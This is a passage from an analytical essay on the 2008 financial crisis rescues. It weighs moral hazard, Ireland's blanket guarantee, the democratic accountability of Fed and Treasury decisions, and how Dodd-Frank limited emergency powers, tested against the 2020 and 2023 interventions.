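The main long-term objection to the rescues is moral hazard. If creditors expect the government to protect them, they have little reason to check what a bank does with their money, and the bank can borrow cheaply to take larger risks. Shareholders' heavy losses in 2008 do not remove this problem, because governments mainly protected creditors.

Lacker argues that this had been going on for decades. He writes that from the mid-1960s the Fed lent to failing banks so that the FDIC could delay closing them, which gave uninsured creditors time to withdraw their money without a loss. He and other critics point to the rescues of Franklin National Bank in 1974 and Continental Illinois in 1984, each of which strengthened the belief that some banks were too big to fail. On this view, earlier rescues partly caused the fragility that officials faced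 in 2008, and it is hard to tell how fragile the system would have been without them.

The events of 2008 fit this account fairly well. After the Fed protected Bear Stearns's creditors in March, lenders had some reason to expect the same for Lehman's. Later events fit it too. In March 2020 investors ran from money market funds again, and the Fed set up a programme much like the one of 2008. *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility*, by Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues, found that the new programme also helped to stem the withdrawals. But the Fed had to step in a second time even though regulators had tightened the rules for these funds in 2010. In 2023 the authorities protected uninsured creditors of failing regional banks.

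Still, the United States suffered repeated banking panics before it had a central bank, when creditors could expect little help. Lacker attributes those panics to bad laws, which made it slow and costly for banks to issue more notes and left the country with more than 27,000 mostly small banks. Even if he is right, the panics show that a banking system can be fragile without any promise of a bailout.

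Judge replies that a government cannot credibly promise to let banks fail. Once a panic starts, the harm spreads to people who took no risks, and any government will face pressure to break its promise. If so, refusing help in one crisis will do little to discipline banks before the next, so regulators have to limit risk in advance.

Lucas adds that the expectation of a rescue does not make every bank reckless. A healthy bank that can borrow cheaply because of an implied guarantee has reason to be cautious, since it has a profitable business to protect, while a bank close to failure has little to lose and may gamble. But she also thinks such guarantees help the largest banks grow at the expense of smaller ones, which makes the next rescue harder to avoid.

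Moral hazard is therefore a real drawback of the 2008 response, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its size. It is a stronger reason to charge banks and restrict their risks in normal times than to refuse to lend during a run.

### Ireland's overnight guarantee

In Ireland, a fast decision turned out very badly. On the night of 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Anglo Irish Bank was about to run out of cash. Ministers and officials met in Dublin, and by morning the government had decided to guarantee almost all the deposits and most of the bonds of six Irish lenders for two years. The guarantee covered around €400 billion, about twice the country's annual output. Parliament passed the law for it within days.

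Ireland's 2008 bank guarantee seemed to work at first, because deposits flowed back into the banks. But officials had treated the problem as a shortage of cash, when the banks had made enormous losses on loans to property developers. The state eventually put about €64 billion into them, roughly 40% of a year's output. In November 2010 it had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for emergency loans.

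Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, concluded in an official report in 2010 that the guarantee did not cause the bad loans and that some kind of guarantee was probably unavoidable that night. He criticised the guarantee for covering existing long-term bonds and some subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt for repayment and pays more interest in return. Holders of a bond due in 2012 could not demand repayment in 2008, so guaranteeing their bonds did little to stop the panic and made it much harder to impose losses on them later. The FDIC's guarantee two weeks later covered only new bank debt.

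Other countries also made sweeping promises. Judge cites research showing that nine countries offered unlimited deposit insurance during the crisis. She also cites a finding by Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia that a comprehensive plan for restructuring banks had more effect on their need for emergency cash than a blanket guarantee did.

American officials also badly underestimated AIG's needs, but the $182.3 billion they made available was little more than 1% of annual American output, and they could increase their support in stages as they learned more. The Irish government promised twice the country's annual output in one night, before anyone had properly examined the banks' loans, and it could not withdraw the promise without setting off the run it was trying to prevent.

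## Were the interventions democratically accountable?

Irish voters could at least punish the politicians who had issued the guarantee. At the next general election, in February 2011, the main governing party lost almost three-quarters of its seats. Americans who objected to the AIG loan could not vote out the five Fed governors who had approved it.

For many critics of the bailouts, this matters more than what the rescues cost. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

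1. People whom voters can remove should make the choices that distribute large gains and losses among citizens.
2. The rescues of 2008 were choices of that kind.
3. Officials whom voters could not remove made many of them, partly in secret and in close contact with the firms they helped.
4. Many of the rescues therefore lacked democratic accountability.

Someone who thinks the rescues prevented a depression can still accept all four statements.

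### Choosing who bears the loss

Lacker thinks emergency loans have distributional effects even when the borrower pays interest and pledges collateral, because they are credit policy rather than monetary policy. In monetary policy, the Fed creates money to buy government bonds and leaves markets to decide who gets credit. In credit policy, it sells government bonds and lends the proceeds to a borrower it has chosen. The amount of money stays the same, but one firm now has funds that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Because the Fed hands its profits to the Treasury, taxpayers bear any loss. The Fed conceded part of this point in March 2009, when it said in a joint statement with the Treasury that decisions about who should get credit belong to the fiscal authorities.

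The payments to AIG's trading partners are the clearest example. In November 2008 the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the mortgage bonds that AIG had insured, so that AIG could cancel the insurance. Sixteen banks sold it bonds with a face value of $62.1 billion. They received $27.1 billion for the bonds and kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already given them, so they recovered the full face value. Société Générale and Goldman Sachs received the most.

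New York Fed officials had asked eight of the banks to accept less. Seven refused, and the Swiss bank UBS offered a 2% discount if all the others gave one too. The talks lasted only a few days. In November 2009 the TARP inspector general, whose office Congress had created the year before, concluded that the New York Fed's approach had left little chance of a concession.

Officials answered that they could not credibly threaten to let AIG default weeks after rescuing it, and that using their power as bank supervisors to force a discount would have been an abuse. They also paid roughly the market price for the bonds, and the Fed later got its loan back at a profit. But AIG could not have posted much of the collateral without the rescue. It gave its swap customers $22.4 billion between 16 September and the end of 2008, when it depended on public credit. Even if no better bargain was available,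 officials had decided to put taxpayers' money at risk to protect a group of large banks, several of them foreign, from losses.

The premise fits the general lending programmes less well. Auctioning loans to any sound bank still favoured borrowers over people with cash to invest, but officials did not choose which individual borrowers would benefit.

### Who made the decisions?

The critics' third premise is only partly right, because the people who made the decisions had very different links to voters.

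| Decision | Who made it | Link to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to Bear Stearns | Four Fed governors | None, except through their appointment |
| AIG loan | Five Fed governors, with Paulson's support | None, except through their appointment |
| Dollar swap lines | The Fed committee that sets interest rates | Weaker still, since some members were Reserve Bank presidents |
| Guarantee of money market funds | Paulson, with Bush's approval | Through the President |
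| FDIC guarantee of bank debt | FDIC and Fed boards and Paulson, after consulting Bush | Partly through the President |
| US purchases of bank shares | Paulson | Through the President, and Congress had voted for the money |
| British purchases of bank shares | Alistair Darling and Gordon Brown | Both were elected members of Parliament |

Accountability through the President was weaker than usual in the autumn of 2008. Bush could not stand again, and both major-party candidates to succeed him, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported the $700 billion plan. Voters who opposed it could still vote that November against members of Congress who had backed it.

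Officials had to talk to bankers constantly, because they had the information and were the only possible buyers. Some ties were harder to excuse. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board of directors while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs and owning its shares, which broke the Fed's rules once Goldman came under its supervision in September 2008. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and while the request was pending, Friedman bought more Goldman shares. He resigned in May 2009 after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the purchases. Directors did not approve emergency loans, and nobody has shown that Friedman influenced one, but the public had no way of checking at the time.

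### What the public found out, and when

Central banks had a serious reason to withhold borrowers' names during the panic, because news of a central bank loan can start a run, as it did at Northern Rock. That reason is much weaker years afterwards.

The Fed wanted to keep the names of its borrowers secret indefinitely. In May 2008 Mark Pittman, a reporter at Bloomberg News, asked under the Freedom of Information Act which banks had borrowed and what collateral they had pledged. The Fed refused, and Bloomberg sued that November. A federal judge ruled for Bloomberg in August 2009, and an appeals court agreed in March 2010. A group of large banks then appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in March 2011. The Fed released the records within days, almost three years after the request. Congress had already forced it to publish details of more than 21,000 other emergency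 transactions on 1 December 2010, and no bank run followed either release.

The AIG payments became public sooner, under political pressure. AIG said in a December 2008 draft of a public filing that the banks had received full value. Lawyers for the New York Fed crossed out the passage, according to emails that a member of Congress released a year later. AIG published the banks' names in March 2009, after lawmakers demanded them for months.

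Three bodies examined the rescues for Congress. The inspector general could subpoena documents and pursue fraud by firms that had taken TARP money. Congressional leaders chose the five members of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which could hold hearings but could not compel anyone to testify. In February 2009 the panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. GAO reported on TARP every 60 days. It had been barred from auditing most of the Fed's lending, and Congress gave it access to the emergency loans only in 2009 and 2010. GAO then found that the New York Fed had let some employees keep shares in companies it was helping.

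These investigators were independent, and much of what the public knows about the rescues comes from them. But none could stop a payment, and their main reports came after the money was paid. Menon thinks the vague wording of section 13(3) also creates a "vacuum of accountability", because neither Congress nor a court has a standard for judging afterwards whether officials used the power well. The AIG rescue partly supports this view. The inspector general could say that the New York Fed had bargained badly with AIG's banks, but the law had no rule about how hard it had to bargain.

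### Three pages for $700 billion

Congress made the biggest decision of the crisis. The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent to Congress on 20 September, would have let him buy mortgage assets from any financial firm based in the United States, on whatever terms he chose. The limit was $700 billion "outstanding at any one time", so he could have sold assets and spent the proceeds again. He could have ignored the usual rules on public contracts, and his first report to Congress would have been due three months after the first purchase. Section 8 would have made his decisions "non-reviewable" by any court or agency.

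Critics called the three-page proposal a blank cheque, and a large group of economists urged Congress not to rush. Over the following week, leaders of both parties expanded it into a 110-page bill. They released the bill on the evening of Sunday 28 September, according to PBS News Hour (2008), and the House of Representatives rejected it the next day by 228 votes to 205. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted against it.

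Elections were five weeks away, and MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) reported that too few members were willing to support such an unpopular measure. Nate Silver's analysis on his website FiveThirtyEight supports this. He counted 38 members in close races, of whom 30 voted no, while the rest of the House split almost evenly, with 197 for and 198 against. Fear of voters clearly influenced the vote, and whether one sees that as accountability or as its main drawback depends on one's view of the bill.

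The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day. The Senate added a higher limit on deposit insurance and about $150 billion of tax breaks, including one for makers of wooden arrows, and passed the bill on 1 October. The House accepted it by 263 to 171 on 3 October. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* shows that Republicans still voted against their own president, by 108 to 91, while Democrats supported him by 172 to 63.

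The final law had more oversight than Paulson's draft and allowed courts some review, though no judge could block the main programmes by injunction. It also gave him wider powers, letting him buy any financial instrument, including shares, if he consulted the Fed chairman and notified Congress in writing. Ten days later he used this power to buy into the nine banks, and on 12 November he announced that he would not buy mortgage assets.

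Many people felt that the Treasury had won support for the law under false pretences, and they had some reason to, because the public debate had been about bad mortgages. But Congress had added the power to buy shares to the law without being asked, so its members could hardly say that Paulson had tricked them.

The rescue of the car makers is harder to defend. In December 2008 the Bush administration asked Congress for a separate law to help them, and the bill died in the Senate. The Treasury then lent them TARP money anyway, on the theory that a car company with a lending arm was a "financial institution". The law professors Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, consider this a reasonable reading, since the law that created TARP defined the term as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks and insurers. They add that Congress might have rejected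 the bill because it was unnecessary. That is legally possible, but it is an unlikely explanation of why senators voted no.

Congress could also block the second half of the $700 billion by passing a resolution within 15 days of the President's request for it. When Bush requested the money in January 2009, on behalf of the incoming Obama administration, the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking it. A week later the House voted 270 to 155 to block it, but this had no effect because both chambers had to object. Even if they had, the President could have vetoed the resolution. The British order against Landsbanki, by contrast, needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament to stay in force.

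### Why Congress gave way

Posner and Vermeule think something like this happens in every serious emergency. They borrow Carl Schmitt's account of how institutions behave but drop most of his philosophy. Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who later joined the Nazi party, argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis.

Before a crisis, they argue, legislators have little reason to prepare, because nobody knows who would gain from an emergency law and so no group lobbies to put it at the top of the agenda. Once the crisis begins, Congress, with two chambers and hundreds of members, is too slow to manage it. Officials therefore act first, under whatever old statute they can find, and then ask for more power. In their account, Congress grants most, but not all, of what the executive requests, because doing nothing looks unacceptable, nobody has time to develop an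 alternative, and no leader wants to be blamed for a collapse.

One Republican said his House colleagues' first choice was for the TARP bill to pass while they voted against it. On 29 September 2008, too many of them voted no, and the bill failed. Posner and Vermeule also point out that the Senate, which is supposed to slow legislation down, acted first to put pressure on the House. Administrations of both parties then stretched the new powers. In 2009, Obama administration officials interpreted a $30 billion limit on the FDIC's liabilities as allowing it to insure up to $850 billion of assets, because it could charge banks higher fees to cover its losses.

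The claim that legislatures can't prepare for crises is too strong. Congress had widened section 13(3) long before 2008, and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the break-up of Bradford & Bingley both relied on laws only months old. In each case legislators were responding to an earlier shock. This suggests that legislatures prepare tolerably well for crises like those they have already seen, but badly for new kinds.

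Politics also restrained the Bush administration more than the phrase "no real choice" implies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration claimed that the Constitution let the President override some statutes. Posner and Vermeule point out that it made no such claim in 2008, and that it went back to Congress after losing the vote. They attribute the difference to Bush's unpopularity and to the obvious winners and losers in a bank rescue.

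They can accept weak legal limits because they rely on elections to keep the executive in check. New Rambler Review's *Review of To the Edge* describes them as willing to give up legal constraints but not political ones. That position works for a president but much less well for the Fed, which they treat as part of the administration because it collaborated closely with the Treasury. Voters removed Bush's party from the White House in November 2008, but Bernanke stayed and Obama reappointed him.

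### When can a democracy delegate such choices?

Everyone allows exceptions to the critics' first premise. Judges settle disputes worth billions, and most democracies let central bankers set interest rates, even though rate changes help borrowers at the expense of savers or the reverse. The question is therefore when elected politicians may delegate such choices.

Paul Tucker, a senior Bank of England official during the crisis and later its deputy governor, has written the most detailed answer. *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) rejects the usual argument that experts should decide because they know more, since an independent body could give its advice in public and leave the decision to a minister. It argues that insulating officials from politics makes sense only when politicians would otherwise be tempted to break a promise that people need to rely on, such as a promise to keep inflation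 low. *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (Tucker, 2016) sets out four conditions based on this reasoning. The table applies them to two kinds of lending in 2008. The verdicts are an interpretation, not Tucker's own.

| Condition for delegating | Loans to sound banks against good collateral | AIG loan |
|---|---|---|
| Society has settled what it wants | Mostly, since central banks had done this for over a century | No, people disagreed sharply about rescuing such firms |
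| The law sets a reasonably clear objective | Partly, since auditors can check collateral and repayment | Hardly, since the law mentioned only "unusual and exigent circumstances" |
| Insulation makes a promise more believable | Yes, depositors stay calm only if they trust that cash will come | Doubtful, since AIG had no such promise |
| Officials make no major choice about who gains and loses | Mostly met | Not met |

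On this view, the critics are right about AIG but largely wrong about ordinary emergency lending. Tucker adds that a central bank should never knowingly lend to a firm that is beyond saving, and should publish in advance how it judges solvency. He admits this judgement is partly a forecast, because the loan may end the panic and restore the firm's value.

His rule for emergencies is that unelected officials should get approval from elected politicians before going beyond what people had understood the officials' limits to be. If an action is technically legal but nobody ever imagined it, officials should at least consult the politicians. He thinks the European Central Bank should have done so.

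Tucker calls the main challenge to this rule the "Hamiltonian objection", after Alexander Hamilton, the American founder who championed a strong executive. It applies when the economy could collapse unless the central bank acts, but the legislature is paralysed, or its members oppose a rescue in public while privately hoping for it. Tucker answers that the burden then falls on the elected executive. But the president's open support might itself ruin the plan, and in that case Tucker finds no clear duty either way. We can then only hope that central bankers are virtuous, which he calls "precarious". He advises writing rules in advance that make such situations as rare as possible.

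Elected politicians knew about the Fed's $85 billion loan to AIG before the public did, and none tried to stop it. In *The Courage to Act*, Bernanke describes how he and Paulson told Bush about the loan on 16 September and received his support. That evening they briefed the leaders of Congress. Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the Fed, asked where it would find $85 billion, and looked stunned when Bernanke replied that it had $800 billion. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, made clear that Congress had not approved the loan and that the decision was Bernanke and Paulson's alone. No law required either meeting, and the leaders of Congress left themselves free to blame the Fed.

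Defenders of the response say that Congress had in effect authorized it in advance, because it had given the Fed the emergency power and could have repealed that power at any time. Afterwards Congress held hearings, ordered audits and rewrote the law. In January 2010 the Senate confirmed Bernanke for a second term by 70 votes to 30, then the narrowest margin for any Fed chairman. These checks made the Fed accountable to some degree, and a central bank in a dictatorship faces nothing comparable.

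Tucker (2020) argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that this defence requires an agency to answer to the legislature for how it uses its powers, and legislators to answer to voters for having granted them. Legislators can do so only if they understand those powers well enough to explain them to a constituent. Frank, who knew more about the Fed than almost any other member of Congress, was surprised by the size of its resources. Before 2008, hardly any voter could have known that members of Congress were responsible for a power to rescue insurance companies. So although Congress had authorised the loan in law, voters had never had a realistic chance to object to that power.

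### Legal, legitimate or merely accepted

The political scientist Philip Wallach began his research on the crisis believing that officials had made a mockery of the rule of law, but he changed his mind. In *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, a Law & Liberty essay based on his book *To the Edge*, he argues that an action can be legitimate without being clearly legal, and vice versa. People may accept a legally doubtful act because they believe it was necessary, trust the leaders responsible, or expect to hold those leaders to account in some other way.

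His main example is the guarantee of money market funds, which he calls probably the most "legally ridiculous" action of 2008. The guarantee stopped the run, and hardly anyone has complained since, even among legal scholars who usually insist on the letter of the law. The AIG loan had a firmer basis in statute but caused far more anger.

Wallach calls the government's style "adhocracy" because it went from one improvised deal to the next without ever stating its principles. He finds this understandable for Bear Stearns in March 2008, harder to accept six months later, and harder still in 2009, when the panic had passed and officials were pushing Chrysler and General Motors through fast bankruptcies on terms that favoured a trade union.

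He is right that legality alone does not settle the matter, and he accurately describes how people judge emergency action. But acceptance is a weak standard for officials because it depends so much on success, which they can't know when they have to decide. If the money market guarantee had failed and cost $50 billion, the same legal argument would probably have become a scandal.

People may also accept an action because they never learned about it or because the losers were unpopular. Wallach himself says that the late improvisations caused little backlash because they mostly hurt groups the public did not sympathise with, but rules should protect unpopular people too. Critics ask whether the public had good reason to accept the rescues, and silence is poor evidence that it did.

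### What voters made of it

Poll results on the bailout depended heavily on the wording of the question. In late September 2008 the Pew Research Center asked whether the government was right to invest billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57% of Americans said yes. In the same few days, a poll for Bloomberg and the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether the government should use taxpayers' dollars to rescue ailing financial firms, and 31% were in favour. Neither result shows clear public support for the plan or opposition to it, and most people had heard of it less than a week earlier.

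The Fed's reputation suffered. In a Gallup poll of July 2009, 30% of Americans rated its work as excellent or good, compared with 53% in 2003. It came last of the nine agencies in the survey, behind the IRS. But unemployment had almost doubled in the year and a half before that poll, and people might have blamed the Fed for failing to prevent the crisis, for rescuing banks or for the state of the economy.

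Voters also found it hard to punish the right people. When Pew asked in July 2010 who had signed TARP into law, 34% correctly named Bush and 47% named Obama. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, however, had voted for TARP, and Republican activists there denied him the nomination for a fourth term that year. Some of them chanted "TARP" as he lost.

The broadest evidence on how financial crises affect voting comes from *Going to Extremes* (2016), in which the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Governing majorities shrank, and protests became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years, and the economists found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions.

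A financial crisis usually brings lost savings, long unemployment and a bank rescue all at once. This study compares countries that went through all of these with countries that went through none, so it cannot separate anger at the rescue from anger at the losses. People often cite it as proof that bailouts breed extremism, but a country that refused to rescue its banks might have seen an even larger swing toward extremism.

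The study also does not cover who made the decisions. In Ireland, elected ministers made the most expensive promise of the crisis, and voters turned against them but did not move to the far right. In the United States, unelected officials made more of the decisions, and anger at the bailouts helped the Tea Party, a movement inside the Republican Party, to grow. Two countries are far too few to show whether people resent a rescue less when it is ordered by politicians they can vote out.

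## How were the emergency powers limited afterwards, and can the agencies still act?

Congress responded to anger over the bailouts with the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010. Congress wanted to prevent another loan like the one to AIG but leave the Fed able to fight a general panic, so it restricted help for single firms much more tightly than help for whole markets. The investor panic of March 2020 and the runs on several banks in March 2023 give some evidence of how these limits work in practice.

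### What Dodd-Frank took away and added

In 2008 five Fed governors could approve an emergency loan to any company without anyone else's approval. Under the amended section 13(3), the Fed may lend only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility" that the Treasury Secretary has already approved. Borrowers must be solvent, and their collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. Within seven days the Fed must tell two congressional committees who is borrowing and on what terms, though its chair can ask that only the committees' leaders see the names. The public learns the names a year after the programme closes.

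The Act bars any programme that takes assets off a single firm's books, as Maiden Lane did for Bear Stearns, or that helps a single firm avoid bankruptcy. A Fed rule of November 2015 also requires that at least five firms be eligible, so officials cannot get round the law by opening a programme to only two or three.

The FDIC can no longer guarantee new bank debt on its own authority, as it did in October 2008. It relied then on the systemic risk exception, which it may now use only to wind up a failed bank it has taken over, as Walker (2016) explains in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*. To guarantee the debts of healthy banks, the FDIC and Fed boards must each find, by a two-thirds vote, that a severe shortage of cash threatens the financial system. The Treasury Secretary then sets a maximum amount for the guarantees in consultation with the President, and Congress must pass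 a joint resolution before the FDIC can guarantee any debt.

The law that created TARP, which predates Dodd-Frank, separately prohibits the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again.

Dodd-Frank also gave officials an alternative to bankruptcy or a rescue, the only options they had for Lehman and AIG. They can now take over a large financial company that is about to fail if its bankruptcy would endanger others. The Fed Board and, for most kinds of firm, the FDIC must recommend the takeover by two-thirds votes, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. If the company's directors object, a federal judge in Washington has 24 hours to rule, and the takeover goes ahead if the judge does not rule in time. The FDIC removes the managers responsible for the failure and keeps essential business running with money borrowed from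 the Treasury. Shareholders and then creditors bear the losses, and a levy on other large financial firms covers anything the FDIC cannot repay.

| What officials did in 2008 | Current law | Could they repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Bear Stearns and AIG | Only broad programmes, with Treasury approval | No |
| Companies to hold one firm's unwanted assets | Excluded by Dodd-Frank | No |
| Fed credit for commercial paper and money market funds | Broad programmes, with Treasury approval | Yes, as in 2020 |
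| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | Banned since October 2008 | Only if Congress lifts the ban |
| FDIC guarantee of new bank debt | Joint resolution of Congress | Only with Congress's consent |
| Purchases of bank shares with TARP money | Power expired in October 2010 | Only with a new law |
| Dollar swap lines | Unchanged, under another section of the Federal Reserve Act | Yes, as in 2020 |

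### March 2020: the old programmes return

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors sold almost anything they could to raise cash and pulled money out of money market funds that lent to companies. On 17 March the Fed announced that it was reviving its 2008 programmes for commercial paper and for securities firms. The next day it announced the money market programme that Anadu and colleagues later studied. Loans to securities firms began on 20 March and money market loans on 23 March. The commercial paper programme did not open until 14 April, four weeks after it was announced, even though staff could copy the 2008 version.

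The need for Treasury approval caused no obvious delay. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin also set aside $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to absorb losses on the money market loans. A ban kept him from using that money to guarantee money market funds, but he could still use it to protect the Fed as it lent against the funds' assets, which was a close substitute.

On 23 March the Fed announced that it would also buy corporate bonds, which it had not done in 2008. Congress was already negotiating a relief law, the CARES Act. The Senate passed it by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March. On 27 March the House approved it by voice vote and President Trump signed it. It gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to absorb losses on Fed programmes.

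That money could support a much larger amount of lending. If the Treasury puts $50 billion into a company set up to buy bonds and the Fed lends the company $450 billion, the company can buy $500 billion of bonds and lose a tenth of their value before the Fed loses anything. On 9 April the Fed said its latest measures would provide up to $2.3 trillion in loans.

Congress also relaxed two of the limits until the end of the year. It suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds and approved in advance any FDIC guarantee of bank debt. The agencies used neither power. They also lent far less than they had announced. A programme that could have lent $500 billion to state and local governments had only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's public transport authority. Corporate bond prices had largely recovered before the Fed bought its first bond, so its promise to buy probably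 caused much of the recovery, just as the promise to guarantee money market funds had steadied them in 2008.

The Treasury's veto mattered more when the programmes ended. On 19 November 2020, shortly after Trump lost the presidential election, Mnuchin announced that he would not extend the programmes backed by CARES Act money beyond 31 December, and asked the Fed to return the unused money. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep the programmes open, but it had to close them. Congress then took back $429 billion and restricted the Treasury's power to finance the same programmes again. Mnuchin's defenders said that markets no longer needed the help, while critics accused him of limiting what the next administration could do. An official who answered to the President had overruled the central bank, which no official could have done in 2008.

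The response in March 2020 shows that the Fed can still act quickly even though its programmes must be broad and have Treasury approval, at least when the Fed and the Treasury agree. The votes in Congress also went far more smoothly than those on TARP. But the virus had hit nearly every business at once, and hardly anyone blamed the borrowers for it.

### March 2023: two banks and their uninsured depositors

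Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology companies, and about 94% of the money deposited there was above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On Thursday 9 March 2023, a day after SVB announced a loss on some of these bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the next morning, when California's regulator closed the bank. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday 12 March.

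Uninsured depositors of a failed bank normally have to wait while the FDIC sells its assets, and they may lose part of their money. That Sunday the FDIC and Fed boards voted unanimously to use the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Biden. The authorities announced that evening that every depositor of both banks would have full access to their money on Monday. They did not protect shareholders or some of the bondholders. In November the FDIC put the cost of covering uninsured deposits at about $16 billion, which it had to recover through a special charge on other banks.

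Menon objects that SVB was only the sixteenth-largest bank in the country and that the statute gave little guidance on whether its failure justified the exception. Congress had eased the rules for banks of that size in 2018, partly because it considered them less dangerous to the system. But the officials had evidence that depositors were leaving other regional banks too, and a wrong decision could have let the run spread by Monday morning.

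On the same Sunday, the Fed used section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds valued at face value. A bank could therefore borrow $100 million against bonds that would repay $100 million at maturity but would have sold for only $85 million that day. The Treasury put up $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund in case of losses. Borrowing under the program peaked at more than $160 billion.

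Dodd-Frank required collateral good enough to protect taxpayers, and a loan larger than the collateral's market price may not meet that requirement. The Fed could answer that the bonds carried almost no risk of default and that a borrowing bank owed the full amount even if their price fell. That answer is reasonable, but the programme was meant to help banks that could not afford to sell their bonds at market prices. The Fed's lawyers could still interpret the collateral requirement generously, as they had in 2008.

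### Would the limits have made 2008 worse?

The hardest case under the new law is a single huge non-bank that runs out of cash, and neither later shock included one. Walker, a retired bank lawyer who began his career at the Fed, thinks that in such a case the limits leave the financial system much more vulnerable than it was before the crisis. He believes the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG and the FDIC's guarantees prevented a global collapse, and that the law now bars officials from doing any of these on their own authority. He would let the Fed lend again to a single firm if it is solvent, has good collateral and pays a penalty rate, and let the FDIC guarantee new bank debt in a severe crisis without a vote in Congress.

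The people who ran the response disagree about whether the limits are too strict. Walker quotes Timothy Geithner's complaint that the Act does not provide "enough emergency bailout authority". Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC, wrote that the rules on the Fed should, if anything, be tighter.

Walker is much too confident about what would have happened without the rescues, since nobody can observe it. His own conditions might not have saved AIG, because private bankers doubted in September 2008 that it was solvent. But his worry about guarantees is serious, because the President has to tell Congress publicly that a severe shortage of cash threatens the banks before the FDIC can act. Creditors would hear this while legislators were still debating. Congress avoided the problem in 2020 by consenting in advance, but next time it may not be in session or in agreement.

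Supporters of the limits reply that the FDIC can now wind up a firm like AIG instead of rescuing it. That may work, but regulators did not use the procedure in 2020 or 2023, and the closest foreign example is discouraging. Switzerland had a plan for winding up a giant bank, but when Credit Suisse nearly failed in March 2023, the authorities thought that carrying out the plan could start a wider panic. They instead used emergency decrees to arrange a takeover by UBS, a rival bank, with public guarantees. US officials may well hesitate to try an untested procedure in a crisis, and if the Fed cannot lend to the firm, they will have fewer alternatives than the Swiss did.

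In *Guarantor of Last Resort*, Judge proposes that Congress instead create an emergency authority for the government to temporarily guarantee short-term debts that ordinary deposit insurance does not cover. She thinks officials in a panic have two conflicting jobs, stopping the run and dealing with the losses behind it. Cheap central bank loans can stop the run well enough that everybody postpones dealing with the losses. The guarantee would remove creditors' reason to run, and its expiry would give officials a deadline for finding out which firms were insolvent and deciding who should bear the losses.

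The proposal fits Judge's criticism of the Fed's first year of lending. The danger is that officials will extend the guarantee if losses remain at the deadline, because letting it lapse could restart the run. Ireland's guarantee had a two-year limit, but when it expired the state was still backing much of the banks' debt. A guarantee limited to new or short-term debt would at least avoid Ireland's mistake of covering existing long-term bonds.

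### Stricter judges or clearer statutes?

These proposals concern which tools officials should have, but there is also a dispute about who should check that officials use them lawfully. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

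Menon is responding to a 2025 note in the *Virginia Law Review Online* by Samer Saffarini, who welcomes the change for banking regulators. Saffarini argues that regulators will stop "crying wolf" if they expect a judge to examine whether an emergency really existed and whether the law covered their response. Firms will then have less reason to count on a rescue, which reduces moral hazard. He accepts that regulators need some deference in a true emergency, and expects them to still act decisively in one.

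Menon doubts that they would. Judges work slowly and review actions after the fact, while a run can destroy a firm within a day or two. The more important effect would be on officials deciding whether to risk a lawsuit. A court that cancelled a large rescue halfway through could cause a new panic, and the agency would take the blame. Menon adds that under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in 2022, judges want clear authorisation from Congress for actions of vast economic significance. That test depends on the size of the action, not on whether the emergency is real, so rescues in the worst crises would be the most legally doubtful.

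Both may overestimate the courts. Courts can act only if somebody sues, and firms that receive help seldom do. AIG's shareholders did, but their case ended without a binding answer. Menon also mentions that the insurer MetLife persuaded a judge in 2016 to cancel its designation as systemically important, but that case concerned regulation, not a rescue. *Loper Bright* also leaves agencies with whatever discretion a statute explicitly gives them, and section 13(3) still requires security that satisfies the Reserve Bank. A judge could decide how far that discretion extends but would probably not revalue the collateral.

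Menon's own solution is for Congress to write "legible emergency powers" before the next crisis. They have to meet three requirements:

1. The statute defines the factual triggers, meaning the facts that officials must find before they may use the power.
2. The statute limits the scope of the tools, so that officials know in advance what they may do and may do nothing else.
3. The statute requires transparency from the moment officials begin to act.

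(His introduction once lists duration instead of transparency, but his abstract and conclusion both give the three above.) He argues that officials who meet such conditions can act faster, because nobody can seriously question their authority. He concedes that they would lose the freedom to act when the triggers are not met, but considers the trade worthwhile.

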